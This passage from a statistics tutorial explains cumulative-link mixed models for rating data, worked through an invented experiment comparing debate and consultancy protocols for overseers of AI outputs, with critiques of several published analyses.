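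This formula treats all ratings as independent. An analysis of the invented experiment would also need terms for overseers and outputs, which the package's `clmm` function can include.

The formula also assumes equal latent spreads under the two protocols, which can produce the false alarms described earlier. Adding `scale = ~ protocol` relaxes this assumption by fitting

logit P(rating ≤ *k*) = (θₖ − η) / e^(ζx),

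where e^ζ is the spread under debate relative to consultancy. If debate doubled the spread, ζ would be ln 2, or 0.69. The effect of debate on the odds would then differ from one threshold to the next, and no single odds ratio could summarize it.

The R package *brms* fits the Bayesian equivalent. The researcher specifies a prior distribution, which describes which values of each parameter are plausible before seeing the data. The program combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution. A 95 per cent credible interval contains the parameter with 95 per cent probability, given the model and the prior. *Ordinal Models* uses *brms* to compare festivalgoers who had taken hallucinogens in the previous 24 hours with those who had not. The difference in mood was 0.39 on the probit scale, with a credible interval from 0.21 to 0.56. A second model allowed the two groups to have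 different spreads but gave little evidence that they did.

### Reporting the result

Few readers will know whether a log-odds effect of 0.8 is large. A report should translate it into the probability of each grade under each protocol, and into a difference in the average rating that the model predicts. For the case worked by hand, the team could write:

> For outputs of this reference grade, an estimated 27 per cent of ratings are 4 or 5 under consultancy, compared with 45 per cent under debate. The expected rating rises from 2.85 to 3.33, about half a grade.

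By the same translation, the festival model predicts that about 25 per cent of people who had not taken hallucinogens would give their mood the top grade, compared with 38 per cent of those who had. The actual figures were 25 and 37 per cent.

The expected rating weights every step between grades equally, but the estimated probabilities do not depend on that weighting. Publishing all five probabilities lets readers apply different weights.

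Researchers also need to report which outputs the difference applies to, because the same latent shift changes the average less near the top of the scale.

The difference in expected rating should also be reported with an interval. If the 95 per cent interval for β ran from 0.5 to 1.1, putting those limits into the model would give a difference of 0.30 to 0.66 of a grade. This shortcut ignores uncertainty in the thresholds. Syiem and Velloso used a bootstrap to obtain intervals on the original rating scale.

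Odds ratios are easy to mistake for ratios of probabilities. An odds ratio of 2.23 does not mean that high ratings become 2.23 times as likely:

| Rating | Probability, consultancy | Probability, debate | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 0.881 | 0.943 | 1.07 | 2.23 |
| 4 or higher | 0.269 | 0.450 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.154 | 2.04 | 2.23 |

Syiem and Velloso mistakenly treat a change in odds as a change in probability in their advice on reporting. They convert the logit coefficient of −1.20 for physical demand into an odds ratio of 0.303, and suggest describing the group as 70 per cent less likely to report higher demand. The odds are 70 per cent lower, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. A probability of 50 per cent would fall by just over half, to 23 per cent, while a probability of 90 per cent would fall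 by less than a fifth, to 73 per cent.

### An applied case: Skewed Score

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies the cumulative logit model to AI evaluation. Its framework is for assessing autograders, which are language models that grade other models' outputs and are therefore overseers in the sense used here. All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about how real autograders behave.

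In the main example, a researcher called Florence grades 100 answers from 1 to 10 and then has an autograder grade the same answers. Dubois and colleagues model the scores as

logit P(score ≤ *j*) = cⱼ − φ, with φ = β₀ + β₁X.

This is the equation used above, with c for the thresholds (here called cutpoints) and φ for η. X is +1 for the autograder and −1 for Florence, which is called effect coding. β₀ is therefore the average of the two graders on the latent scale, and β₁ is half the difference between them. With this coding, the protocol effect of 0.8 worked out by hand would appear as a coefficient of 0.4. The analyst has to double the coefficient before converting it to an odds ratio, because converting 0.4 directly would give 1.49 instead of the correct 2.23.

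The model has both an intercept, β₀, and a full set of cutpoints, but the data can only determine the differences between them. The analysis is Bayesian, so the priors can fix the location of the scale. The first cutpoint has a normal prior with mean −4 and a standard deviation of only 0.2. The values of β₀ and the cutpoints therefore depend partly on where the researchers anchored the scale. The difference between the graders, 2β₁, does not depend on the anchor, because shifting β₀ and all the cutpoints by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

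#### Comparing models and defining a negligible effect

Florence tests whether the grader matters by comparing this model with one that leaves out β₁. She uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each score if it were fitted to all the others, and a related measure, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). In the simulated data, the model with a grader effect predicts clearly better. Dubois and colleagues warn that better prediction does not by itself establish a particular effect, so Florence also checks the credible interval for the difference. The interval lies entirely below zero, which means the autograder grades more harshly than she does. When two models predict about equally well, Dubois and colleagues recommend the simpler one unless theory or easier interpretation justifies the other.

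A clear difference may still be too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a range of negligible effects, called a region of practical equivalence. A common choice is 0.1 standard deviations either side of zero, or about −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale. If the whole credible interval lies inside the range, Florence can treat the two graders as equivalent in practice.

However, they apply this range to the grader coefficient, which is only half the difference between the graders, so a full difference as large as 0.36 could still count as negligible. With the thresholds from the hand-worked case, a difference of 0.18 raises the average rating from 2.85 by 0.11 of a grade, and a difference of 0.36 raises it by 0.22. Researchers comparing protocols should apply the range to the full difference. They should choose it before seeing the results, based on how large a change in ratings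 would affect a decision.

#### Reading the cutpoints

Dubois and colleagues also use the cutpoints to examine the grading scale. In their example, neighbouring cutpoints are 0.62 to 1.82 apart, with the widest gaps in the upper middle of the scale. An answer has to improve more on the latent scale to cross a wide gap than a narrow one. They suggest Florence could add intermediate grades where the gaps are wide. Their table lists ten cutpoints, although a ten-grade scale has only nine.

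The priors may also influence these gaps. They imply a typical gap of about 0.9, and several estimated gaps near the ends of the scale are close to that. Where a grade has few ratings, the estimated width of its band may reflect the prior more than the graders' behaviour. Refitting the model with wider priors would show how much the estimates depend on them.

#### Adding models and answers to the analysis

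The framework can assess the graders and the outputs at the same time. In the next example, two language models each answer 50 questions, and Florence and her autograder grade all 100 answers. A second effect-coded coefficient measures the difference between the two models, while β₁ still measures the difference between the graders. A team studying oversight could instead use the second coefficient to compare debate with consultancy.

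Further terms for each combination of grader and model can be added to test whether an autograder favours answers from its own model family. In the simulated data, an autograder seems to favour its own family, but the credible intervals for the two combinations partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that more data is needed. The credible interval for the difference between the two combinations would be a more direct check, and it can exclude zero even when the separate intervals overlap.

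The fitted model can also help explain why graders disagree. Krippendorff's α measures agreement between graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In another simulated example, α is below zero. When Florence generates new scores from the fitted model without each grader's overall severity, α rises substantially. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from some graders being consistently harsher than others rather than from inconsistent judgements of the answers.

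## Choosing the effect that shows better judgement

Suppose the invented experiment produces these average ratings:

| Protocol | Reference grade 4 | Reference grade 2 | Gap | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.70 |
| Debate | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.15 |

Overseers rate both kinds of output higher under consultancy, but that alone doesn't favour either protocol. The consultants may have talked overseers into generous grades, or the critics in the debates may have persuaded them to underrate good work. As in the study by Saunders and colleagues, a lower average may only mean that overseers graded more strictly.

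The gap between the grades given to the two groups of outputs is more informative. Experts put the groups two grades apart, while overseers separate them by 1.1 grades under debate and only 0.8 under consultancy.

### Severity and discrimination

Besides severity, a protocol can affect discrimination, which is how strongly ratings rise with the reference grade. A cumulative-link model can estimate both effects if it includes protocol, reference grade and their interaction:

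η = β₁D + β₂G + β₃DG.

D is 0 for consultancy and 1 for debate. G is −½ for outputs with a reference grade of 2 and +½ for those with a 4. The coefficients then have these meanings:

- **β₁** is the effect of debate on severity, averaged over the two kinds of output. A negative value means lower ratings.
- **β₂** is the latent gap between better and worse outputs under consultancy.
- **β₃** is the amount by which debate widens that gap, so it answers the question of which protocol helps overseers judge better.

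With the thresholds from the hand-worked case (−2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5), the four averages in the table correspond to β₁ = −0.95, β₂ = 1.42 and β₃ = 0.41. The latent gap is therefore 1.42 under consultancy and 1.84 under debate.

In R, the formula is `rating ~ protocol * G`, where the asterisk includes both separate effects and their interaction. The meaning of β₁ depends on how G is coded. If G were 0 for the worse outputs and 1 for the better ones, β₁ would be the effect of debate on the worse outputs alone, −1.16, and β₃ would still be 0.41.

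Signal detection theory makes the same distinction. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) describes it as separating response bias from true discriminability, and shows how to estimate both with ordinary regression tools. In the invented experiment, a better output is the signal and a worse one is the noise. The thresholds are the criteria overseers use to choose a grade. With a probit link and equal spreads, β₂ is the discriminability measure d′ (d-prime) under consultancy, and β₃ is the change in d′ from consultancy to debate.

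We can't tell from the ratings why debate makes overseers grade more harshly, because the ratings determine only the distances between judged quality and the thresholds. Debate may make the outputs look worse, or it may make overseers demand more for the same grade.

If the model allows the two protocols to have different latent spreads, β₃ alone no longer shows which one discriminates better. Discrimination depends on the gap relative to the spread, so the analyst has to divide debate's gap by the ratio of its spread to consultancy's. If debate's gap is 1.84 and its spread is 1.5 times as wide as consultancy's, the adjusted gap is about 1.2, which is less than consultancy's 1.42.

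### Three outcomes to choose from

A team could analyse the rating itself, its distance from the reference grade, or an expert's grade of what the overseer wrote. The effect of interest is a different coefficient in each case.

| Outcome | Coefficient that answers the question | Sign if debate is better | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, with reference grade as a predictor | protocol × reference grade | positive | depends on the scale |
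| Distance between rating and reference grade | protocol | negative | mixes severity with discrimination |
| Expert's grade of the overseer's written assessment | protocol | positive | depends on the experts' own severity and taste |

Distance conveniently gives each rating a single error score, but it can improve merely because overseers become more severe. With the thresholds used above, the average distance from the reference grade is 1.08 under consultancy and 0.87 under debate. If all judgements under consultancy fell by 0.95 on the latent scale and the gap stayed the same, the distance would drop to 0.93, so severity alone would account for about 70 per cent of the apparent improvement. Telling consultancy overseers to mark harder might achieve the same reduction.

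Distance is still useful. If a company will act on the grades as they stand, a protocol that corrects inflated grades is valuable even if overseers don't rank the outputs any better. The team should then describe the result as more accurate grades and report discrimination separately.

The third outcome suits experiments in which overseers write an assessment, such as a list of faults. Experts grade each assessment, and the protocol coefficient directly compares the quality of assessments under the two protocols. McAleese and colleagues used this kind of outcome when they asked people to rate critiques of code. The experts' severity now matters instead of the overseers', so every expert should grade assessments from both protocols without knowing which is which. A well-written assessment can still reach the wrong verdict, so the team needs to tell the experts what to reward.

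Dubois and colleagues suggest adding response length as a predictor to test whether graders favour longer text. But debate may lead overseers to write more because they have heard more arguments. If the extra text describes real faults that the critic exposed, adjusting for length would remove part of debate's benefit. The team should report the protocol effect with and without the adjustment.

### Difference scores assume equal steps

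Analysing differences between ratings assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test does, even if the differences then go into an ordinal model. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from licensed therapists with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. For each question, participants (150 members of the public and 23 therapists) read one answer by a therapist and one by a language model, and rated both on five-point scales. For the members of the public, the researchers subtracted the rating of the therapist's answer from the rating of the model's answer. They analysed these differences, which ran from −4 to 4, using a cumulative-link model with a random intercept for each participant.

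A participant who rated the two answers 2 and 1 has a difference of 1, as does a participant who rated them 5 and 4, so the ordinal model puts both in the same category. Its thresholds allow the step from a difference of 0 to 1 to be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2, but they can't recover the original ratings. The ends of the scale also limit the difference. If the therapist's answer got a 5, the AI model's answer can't score higher.

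Distance from a reference grade has the same flaw, since a rating of 4 for an output of grade 2 counts the same as a rating of 2 for an output of grade 4. Keeping each rating in its own row fixes this. In the therapist study, the model would include the answer's author as a predictor and use random effects to link the two ratings in each pair.

The same study shows that an interaction can change the meaning of another coefficient. Wang and colleagues report that Gemini's answers were rated significantly lower than ChatGPT's, with a coefficient of −1.16. But their model includes interactions between the language model and the participant's experience of therapy, so −1.16 applies only to participants who had never had therapy. For those with less than a year of therapy, the estimate is −1.16 + 1.75 = 0.59, which favours Gemini.

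### Why the interaction depends on the scale

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example of how a change of scale creates an interaction. On a 100 km drive, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when the driver goes from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when the driver goes from 60 to 70.

Differences in average ratings also shrink near the top of the scale. With the thresholds used above, increasing η from 0 to 1 raises the average rating by 0.60 points, but increasing it from 2.5 to 3.5 raises it by only 0.37. Suppose debate places worse and better outputs at 0 and 1, and consultancy places them at 2.5 and 3.5. The two protocols discriminate equally well on the latent scale, and debate is just more severe. The average ratings would still show a wider gap under debate, and an interaction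 would appear in a linear model.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which interactions avoid this problem. In the article's example of a memory experiment with two conditions, people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition. If better memory always means a higher chance of recall, the researcher can conclude that one condition leads to better memory and that memory fades with time. Whether it fades *faster* in one condition depends on the exact relation between memory and recall, and some plausible relations remove or reverse the difference. Only a crossover interaction, where one factor reverses the order of the other's levels, holds under every relation that preserves order.

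For debate, a crossover would mean higher ratings than consultancy for the better outputs and lower ratings for the worse ones. The invented experiment has no crossover, since debate lowers both. A quick way to check is to compare three contrasts:

- The two gaps between better and worse outputs add up to 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9.
- The two differences between protocols add up to 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1.
- The gaps differ by 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3.

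A crossover requires the last number to be larger than at least one of the others. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) generalize this rule in the subtitle of *Buy three but get only two*, which says that the smallest effect in a two-by-two ANOVA is "always uninterpretable".

That is too pessimistic when researchers know something about the scale. Both gaps in the invented experiment include the stretch from 3.3 to 3.7, so the comparison depends on whether the step from 2.6 to 3.3 is larger than the step from 3.7 to 4.1. For the interaction to vanish, a point near the top of the scale would have to be worth 1.75 times as much as a point near the middle. With the thresholds used here, it is worth only about 1.1 times as much, so debate still has the wider latent gap. If the estimated thresholds had been further apart at the top, debate might not have had the wider gap.

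Debate might also leave the better outputs' ratings unchanged and lower only those of the worse outputs. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this type of interaction borderline, because it relies on one difference being exactly zero. A non-significant difference doesn't show that the true difference is zero, especially near the ceiling, where real differences are hard to detect.

Crossovers seem to be rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as impossible to remove by a change of scale. They also gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, a questionnaire about invented results, and only four recognized the interaction that a change of scale could remove.

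More recently, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) found in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* that linear models produce spurious interactions when a scale has unequal steps or cuts off extreme values, even if it cuts off relatively few. They cite a study of genetics, trauma and depression that found a significant interaction with a linear model but not with a logistic one. *Interacting With Curves* warns that in realistic situations, a linear model fitted to curved effects can have a false-positive rate of 100 per cent for interactions.

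An ordinal model reduces the risk from the ends of the scale, but its interaction still depends on the latent scale it assumes. Loftus's guarantee for crossovers also holds only if judged quality relates to average rating in the same way in every condition. If debate widens the latent spread, that relation differs between protocols, and a crossover in the average ratings may not reflect a crossover in judged quality.

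### When the raw and latent scales disagree

One protocol can have a wider latent gap than another but a smaller gap in average ratings. If worse and better outputs were at 2.5 and 3.8 on the latent scale under consultancy, the latent gap would be 1.3, wider than debate's gap of 1 (from 0 to 1). But consultancy's gap in average ratings would be only 0.45, compared with 0.60 for debate.

The right scale depends on what the team wants to know, as with the choice between latent means and average grades. The raw gap suits a team that cares about average grades. The latent gap is a better measure for a claim that debate helps people tell good work from bad, because it doesn't shrink just because a protocol's ratings are close to the top. The team should choose before seeing the data but report both gaps, along with the full distribution of grades for each protocol and reference grade. If one protocol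 has the larger raw gap and the other has the larger latent gap, the sensible conclusion is that the protocols differ in severity and that the evidence on discrimination depends on the scale.

A third measure helps because it uses only the order of the grades. It is the probability that a randomly drawn rating of a better output is higher than a randomly drawn rating of a worse output under the same protocol, counting ties as half. Signal detection researchers call this the area under the ROC curve. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With the thresholds used above, the invented experiment gives 71 per cent for consultancy and 76 per cent for debate.

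Severity can still affect this probability a little. In the example where both protocols had a latent gap of 1, consultancy gets 62 per cent and debate 65, because many of consultancy's ratings tie at 5. A difference of two or three percentage points between protocols with very different averages is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination.

### Errors in the reference grade

All these comparisons treat the experts' grades as correct. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of the outputs experts put in each group belong in the other. Averaging over these mixed groups shrinks both gaps to 80 per cent of their true size, so observed gaps of 0.8 and 1.1 would mean true gaps of 1.0 and about 1.4. The difference between protocols also shrinks, from 0.375 to 0.3, so random grading errors make a real effect harder to detect. They don't create a difference between raw gaps that are truly equal,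 because both protocols use the same outputs.

Errors that experts share with overseers are more serious. Experts may miss a subtle mistake in an output and give it a reference grade of 4. If a critic in a debate then finds the mistake and persuades the overseer to give a 2, the analysis will count that correct judgement against debate. If experts instead read the debates before grading, they may adopt the critics' views and make debate look better than it is.

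At least two experts should therefore grade each output independently, without seeing any session. The team can repeat the analysis using only the outputs on which the experts agreed. It should also have experts re-examine the outputs that most debate overseers graded very differently from the reference, along with a random sample of the others. Checking only the disagreements would tend to move the reference grades towards the debate overseers' grades.

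### Fixing the contrast and correcting for several comparisons

A team that can choose between severity, discrimination and distance, on the raw or latent scale, has several chances of finding a significant result. It can avoid this by writing down one primary contrast before collecting data:

> The primary contrast is the protocol × reference grade coefficient on the logit scale, comparing debate with consultancy. A positive coefficient means that debate improves discrimination. We will report the effect on severity and the gap in average ratings as secondary results.

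The plan should also specify how the predictors are coded, the random effects for overseers and outputs, and the smallest change in the gap that would matter in practice. The standard error of the gap depends on the random effects.

The number of pairwise tests grows with the number of protocols. Four protocols, such as debate, consultancy, critique assistance and no help, form six pairs. If the six tests were independent and none of the protocols differed, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level would be 26 per cent. Testing severity as well would double the number of tests and raise that chance to 46 per cent. If the team only wants to know whether each kind of help beats no help, it needs only three tests of discrimination.

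The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests, so three tests each need a p-value below 0.0167. The Holm correction gives the same protection against false positives and never yields fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. No correction is needed for a claim that requires every test to be significant, such as the claim that debate beats both consultancy and no help.

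The therapist study shows how much the choice of correction can matter. Wang and colleagues ran 18 one-sided tests on the therapists' ratings, six for each language model, and all 18 p-values were below 0.05. They then applied what they described as a Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of 0.001, and only three results passed. They called the correction "likely overly conservative" and maintained that the general trends were still valid.

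The threshold was stricter than it needed to be. Dividing 0.05 by 18 gives 0.0028, and eight of the published p-values are below that. With the Holm correction, 13 remain significant. A team that names its correction in advance doesn't have to argue later that the method wrongly excluded a result it wanted to keep.

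## Adding overseers and outputs as crossed random effects

The invented experiment's 1,440 ratings come from only 24 overseers and 60 outputs, so the model also needs random effects for both. They are crossed because each overseer rates many outputs and many overseers rate each output. If each overseer rated a separate batch of outputs, the outputs would be nested within overseers.

### Why outputs are a sample too

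The analysis treats overseers and outputs as random effects and protocol as a fixed effect, because another team repeating the experiment would recruit different people and generate different outputs but use the same two protocols. Even many ratings from a single overseer, or of a single output, would not be enough to conclude that debate works.

Psychologists accepted this argument for participants long before they accepted it for experimental materials. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark argued that words and sentences have their own peculiarities, just as people do, so a result may hold only for the words in the experiment. He proposed a statistic called min-F′, which allows for both kinds of variation. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, write that many researchers thought min-F′ too strict,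 and that the usual practice became to run one ANOVA on participants and another on items, and to accept an effect if both were significant. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson reported simulations in which either ANOVA alone could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought the argument to social psychology in 2012, in an article whose subtitle refers to a "pervasive but largely ignored problem". Their solution was to model participants and stimuli as crossed random effects.

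The same problem arises with AI outputs. The 30 worse outputs in the invented experiment might happen to contain errors that a critic can explain in a sentence. Debate would then look more useful than it is for outputs in general, however many overseers took part.

Overseers are harder to treat as a sample when they are language models. Two or three models don't usefully represent a wider population, so the analyst should enter them as a fixed effect and limit the conclusions to those models.

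### Random intercepts

The simplest mixed model gives every overseer and every output its own shift on the latent scale:

η = β₁D + β₂G + β₃DG + u₀ₛ + w₀ₜ.

As before, D is the protocol and G is the reference grade. The random intercept u₀ₛ is how far overseer *s* rates above or below average, and w₀ₜ is how far output *t* is rated above or below average. With the thresholds from the hand-worked case, a typical overseer gives a 4 or 5 to 27 per cent of outputs under consultancy, while an overseer with an intercept of −0.8 does so for 14 per cent.

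The program assumes that the intercepts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates its standard deviation. It can then predict each overseer's and each output's intercept. These predictions lie closer to zero than the raw ratings suggest, because an extreme average from a few ratings is partly luck. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

In R, the model is:

```r
clmm(rating ~ protocol * G + (1 | overseer) + (1 | output),
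     data = ratings)
```

The `1` stands for an intercept, and the vertical bar means that the intercept varies across overseers or outputs.

Adding random intercepts usually makes the fixed coefficients larger. A logit model fixes the standard deviation of the residual variation at 1.81, so when the intercepts absorb some of that variation, the coefficients are scaled up. If overseers and outputs each have intercepts with a standard deviation of 0.8, the coefficients grow by about 18 per cent, even though the protocol has the same effect on the ratings. The larger coefficients describe the protocol's effect for a typical overseer judging a typical output. To report probabilities for overseers and outputs in general, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over the random effects instead of setting those effects to zero.

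### Random slopes

A model with only random intercepts assumes that debate affects all overseers and all outputs equally. But some overseers may follow a critic's argument closely while others distrust critics. Some errors take a sentence to expose, while others require knowledge that the overseer lacks. Random slopes allow for such differences:

η = β₁D + β₂G + β₃DG + (u₀ₛ + u₁ₛD + u₂ₛG + u₃ₛDG) + (w₀ₜ + w₁ₜD).

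The team wants to estimate debate's gain, the amount by which debate widens the gap between better and worse outputs. Most of the random effects cancel when the team calculates this gain from average ratings, because every overseer works under both protocols and rates both kinds of output, and every output appears under both protocols.

| Term | What it describes | In debate's gain |
|---|---|---|
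| u₀ₛ | the overseer's general severity | cancels |
| u₁ₛ | how much harsher or milder debate makes the overseer | cancels |
| u₂ₛ | how well the overseer discriminates under consultancy | cancels |
| u₃ₛ | how much debate improves the overseer's discrimination | remains |
| w₀ₜ | how good the output looks for its reference grade | cancels |
| w₁ₜ | how much debate changes the output's ratings | remains |

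The full model in R is:

```r
clmm(rating ~ protocol * G + (protocol * G | overseer) +
       (protocol | output), data = ratings)
```

The output term contains `protocol` but not `G`, because each output has only one reference grade. Output 31 has a grade of 2 in every row, so the ratings can't show how overseers would have responded to it if it had deserved a 4. Barr and colleagues give the equivalent example of a word that belongs to one grammatical class, and explain that infinitely many values of such a slope would fit the data equally well.

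The model has no separate effect for each pairing of overseer and output. Each pair has only one rating, so an overseer's liking for a particular output can't be distinguished from random variation.

Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, gives a general rule for tests of interactions. For each overseer or output, the analyst should find the factors in the interaction that vary within that unit and include a random slope for their combination. The rule applies when there are several ratings per combination, and it leads to different formulas for different designs:

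| Design | Overseer term | Output term |
|---|---|---|
| Every overseer and every output has both protocols | `(protocol * G \| overseer)` | `(protocol \| output)` |
| Each overseer works under one protocol | `(G \| overseer)` | `(protocol \| output)` |
| Each output appears under one protocol | `(protocol * G \| overseer)` | `(1 \| output)` |

### The standard error of debate's gain

The effect of the slopes on the result is easiest to work out with average ratings. Let *p* be the number of overseers and *q* the number of outputs, half of them better and half worse. The uncertainty in debate's gain has three sources:

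- **Overseers.** Each overseer has their own gain, and these gains have a standard deviation of σₛ. The average over *p* overseers has a variance of σₛ²/*p*.
- **Outputs.** Each output has its own difference between debate and consultancy, with a standard deviation of σₜ among outputs of the same reference grade. The average difference has a variance of σₜ²/(*q*/2) for the better outputs and the same for the worse ones. Debate's gain is the better outputs' average difference minus the worse outputs' average difference, so the two variances add up to 4σₜ²/*q*.
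- **Residual variation.** Each of the four combinations of protocol and reference grade has *pq*/4 ratings. With a residual standard deviation of σₑ, each average has a variance of 4σₑ²/(*pq*), and the four together contribute 16σₑ²/(*pq*).

The total is

Var(gain) = σₛ²/*p* + 4σₜ²/*q* + 16σₑ²/(*pq*).

Suppose σₛ is 0.6, σₜ is 0.4 and σₑ is 0.9. With an average gain of 0.30, a σₛ of 0.6 means that debate makes discrimination worse for about three overseers in ten, which is plausible. For 24 overseers and 60 outputs, the variance is 0.0150 + 0.0107 + 0.0090 = 0.0347, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.19. The observed gain of 0.30 has a z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.6 and a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.66.

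A model with only random intercepts would treat the differences in slopes as extra residual variation, as if they were independent across ratings. The residual variance would rise only from 0.81 to about 0.87, and the standard error would be 0.10. The table shows what the team would report with each choice of random effects, and how often each test would give a false positive if debate had no average effect on discrimination.

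| Random slopes in the model | Standard error | z | p-value | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.002 | 30% |
| outputs only | 0.14 | 2.1 | 0.03 | 14% |
| overseers only | 0.16 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 10% |
| overseers and outputs | 0.19 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 5% |

The same 1,440 ratings can therefore give strong evidence for debate or no significant result, depending on which slopes the formula includes. Collecting more outputs would not reduce the 0.015 that comes from overseers, which matters when a team chooses its sample sizes.

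The formula applies to raw ratings in a balanced design with known standard deviations. A cumulative-link model has to estimate the standard deviations on the latent scale, where their values would differ, but the variation among overseers and among outputs enters the standard error in the same way.

### Simulations that leave out slopes or outputs

Barr and colleagues tested this with simulated experiments laid out much like the invented one. Twenty-four participants each responded once to every item, with half of them seeing a given item in one condition and half in the other. The researchers drew the variances of the slopes from the same range as the residual variance, so the slopes were often large. In datasets with no true difference between conditions, models with only random intercepts gave a significant effect 44 per cent of the time with 12 items and 50 per cent of the time with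 24. Models with all the slopes did so about 6 per cent of the time. A version of the variance formula for a simple difference between conditions, using the midpoints of Barr and colleagues' ranges, predicts 45 and 51 per cent for the intercepts-only model, very close to the simulated rates.

An ANOVA that allowed for differences between participants but not between items gave false-positive rates of 18 and 14 per cent. These are too high, but much better than the rates from a mixed model with only random intercepts, because the ANOVA compares the effect with its variation across participants. Reporting "a mixed model with random effects for overseers and outputs" is therefore not enough to show that a study's p-values are sound.

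The slope for the interaction matters most when the interaction is the contrast of interest. In Barr's simulations of a design with one factor between units and one within them, leaving out the slope for the within-unit factor gave false-positive rates of 17, 27 and 40 per cent with 4, 8 and 16 observations per combination. Including it reduced the rate to about 6 per cent. Outputs in the invented experiment have this structure, since reference grade differs between outputs and protocol varies within them. Each output has 12 ratings per protocol.

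Barr also simulated a three-way interaction with two within-unit factors. Models with a random slope for each of these factors but not for their combination had false positive rates of 10 to 24 per cent, slightly higher than models with no random slopes. Models with only the slope for the combination had rates of 5 to 6 per cent. The equivalent for overseers is the random slope for protocol × reference grade.

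He and Lee (2022), in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*, studied what happens when researchers ignore items altogether. In their simulations, 25 or 50 participants gave right-or-wrong responses under two conditions, with 12 or 24 different items in each. Averaging each participant's responses and running an ANOVA produced these false-positive rates when items varied equally under both conditions:

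| Participants | Items per condition | ANOVA on averages | Mixed model with item intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 25 | 24 | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 12 | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 24 | 18.7% | 5.9% |

Doubling the number of participants raised the ANOVA's false-positive rate. More participants give a more precise estimate of the difference between the two sets of items, and the ANOVA attributes that difference to the conditions. The false-positive rate rose as high as 32 per cent when items varied much more under one condition than the other.

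These results apply directly to an oversight experiment that uses debate on some outputs and consultancy on others. In the invented experiment, every output appears under both protocols, so differences in how good the outputs look cancel out, and only differences in debate's effect from one output to another can distort the comparison. But He and Lee's design is common. They found it in 25 of the 145 papers in a 2021 volume of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, and 16 of those 25 used only ANOVA on averages.

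Some research on language models also omits random slopes. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six language models rate the acceptability of actions in moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, alone or after group discussion. They fitted a cumulative-link mixed model with R's *ordinal* package and found that groups gave higher ratings (coefficient 0.31, standard error 0.046). The model had a random intercept for each dilemma and a slope for repeated trials, but no slope for the difference between group and solo ratings, so the effect of discussion was constrained to be the same for every dilemma. However, their next analysis found a clear effect for dilemmas in which the agent harms someone directly and no significant effect for the others. The published standard error is therefore probably too small for a claim about moral dilemmas in general, although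 with a z-value of 6.8, the effect may remain significant with a larger one.

### Simulations of ordinal models with output effects

Barr and colleagues simulated continuous measurements, and He and Lee simulated right-or-wrong responses. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, used ratings from 1 to 5 to estimate the position of each item, such as how concrete a word seems. The equivalent in an oversight experiment would be the judged quality of each output.

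In Taylor and colleagues' first simulation, each of 100 items had a true position on a latent scale and received 25 ratings. They converted the same latent values into grades using five sets of thresholds, one evenly spaced and the others favouring the low, high, middle or extreme grades. The random intercepts from a cumulative-link model tracked the true positions closely with all five sets, whereas average ratings tracked them well only when the thresholds were evenly spaced. Using averages was less of a problem when only the ranking of the items mattered.

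They then simulated 100 participants who differed in severity and rated 25 items each. Adding participant intercepts made the item estimates more accurate when participants varied more than items, and did not reduce accuracy otherwise. Most of the improvement came from correcting the overall scale of the estimates rather than the relative positions of items.

An oversight team could use the same estimates to find outputs that overseers consistently misjudge. If an output has a reference grade of 2 and a large positive intercept, most overseers grade it too high, however severe they are, so it is worth having the experts review it again.

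Taylor and colleagues measured how well the model recovers item positions, but not how often it gives false positives for a difference between conditions. Their results support using random effects in ordinal models, while the evidence on which slopes to include comes from simulations of other kinds of data. Barr and colleagues expect their argument to carry over because the design determines which observations depend on one another.

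They also found that when items and participants differed in latent spread, a model that assumed equal spreads recovered the items' positions almost as well as one that estimated the spreads. This result may not carry over to comparisons of protocols, because they drew the spreads at random, with no link to any condition. The false alarms described earlier happen when one protocol has a systematically wider spread than the other, which this simulation did not include.

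### Is the fullest model always best?

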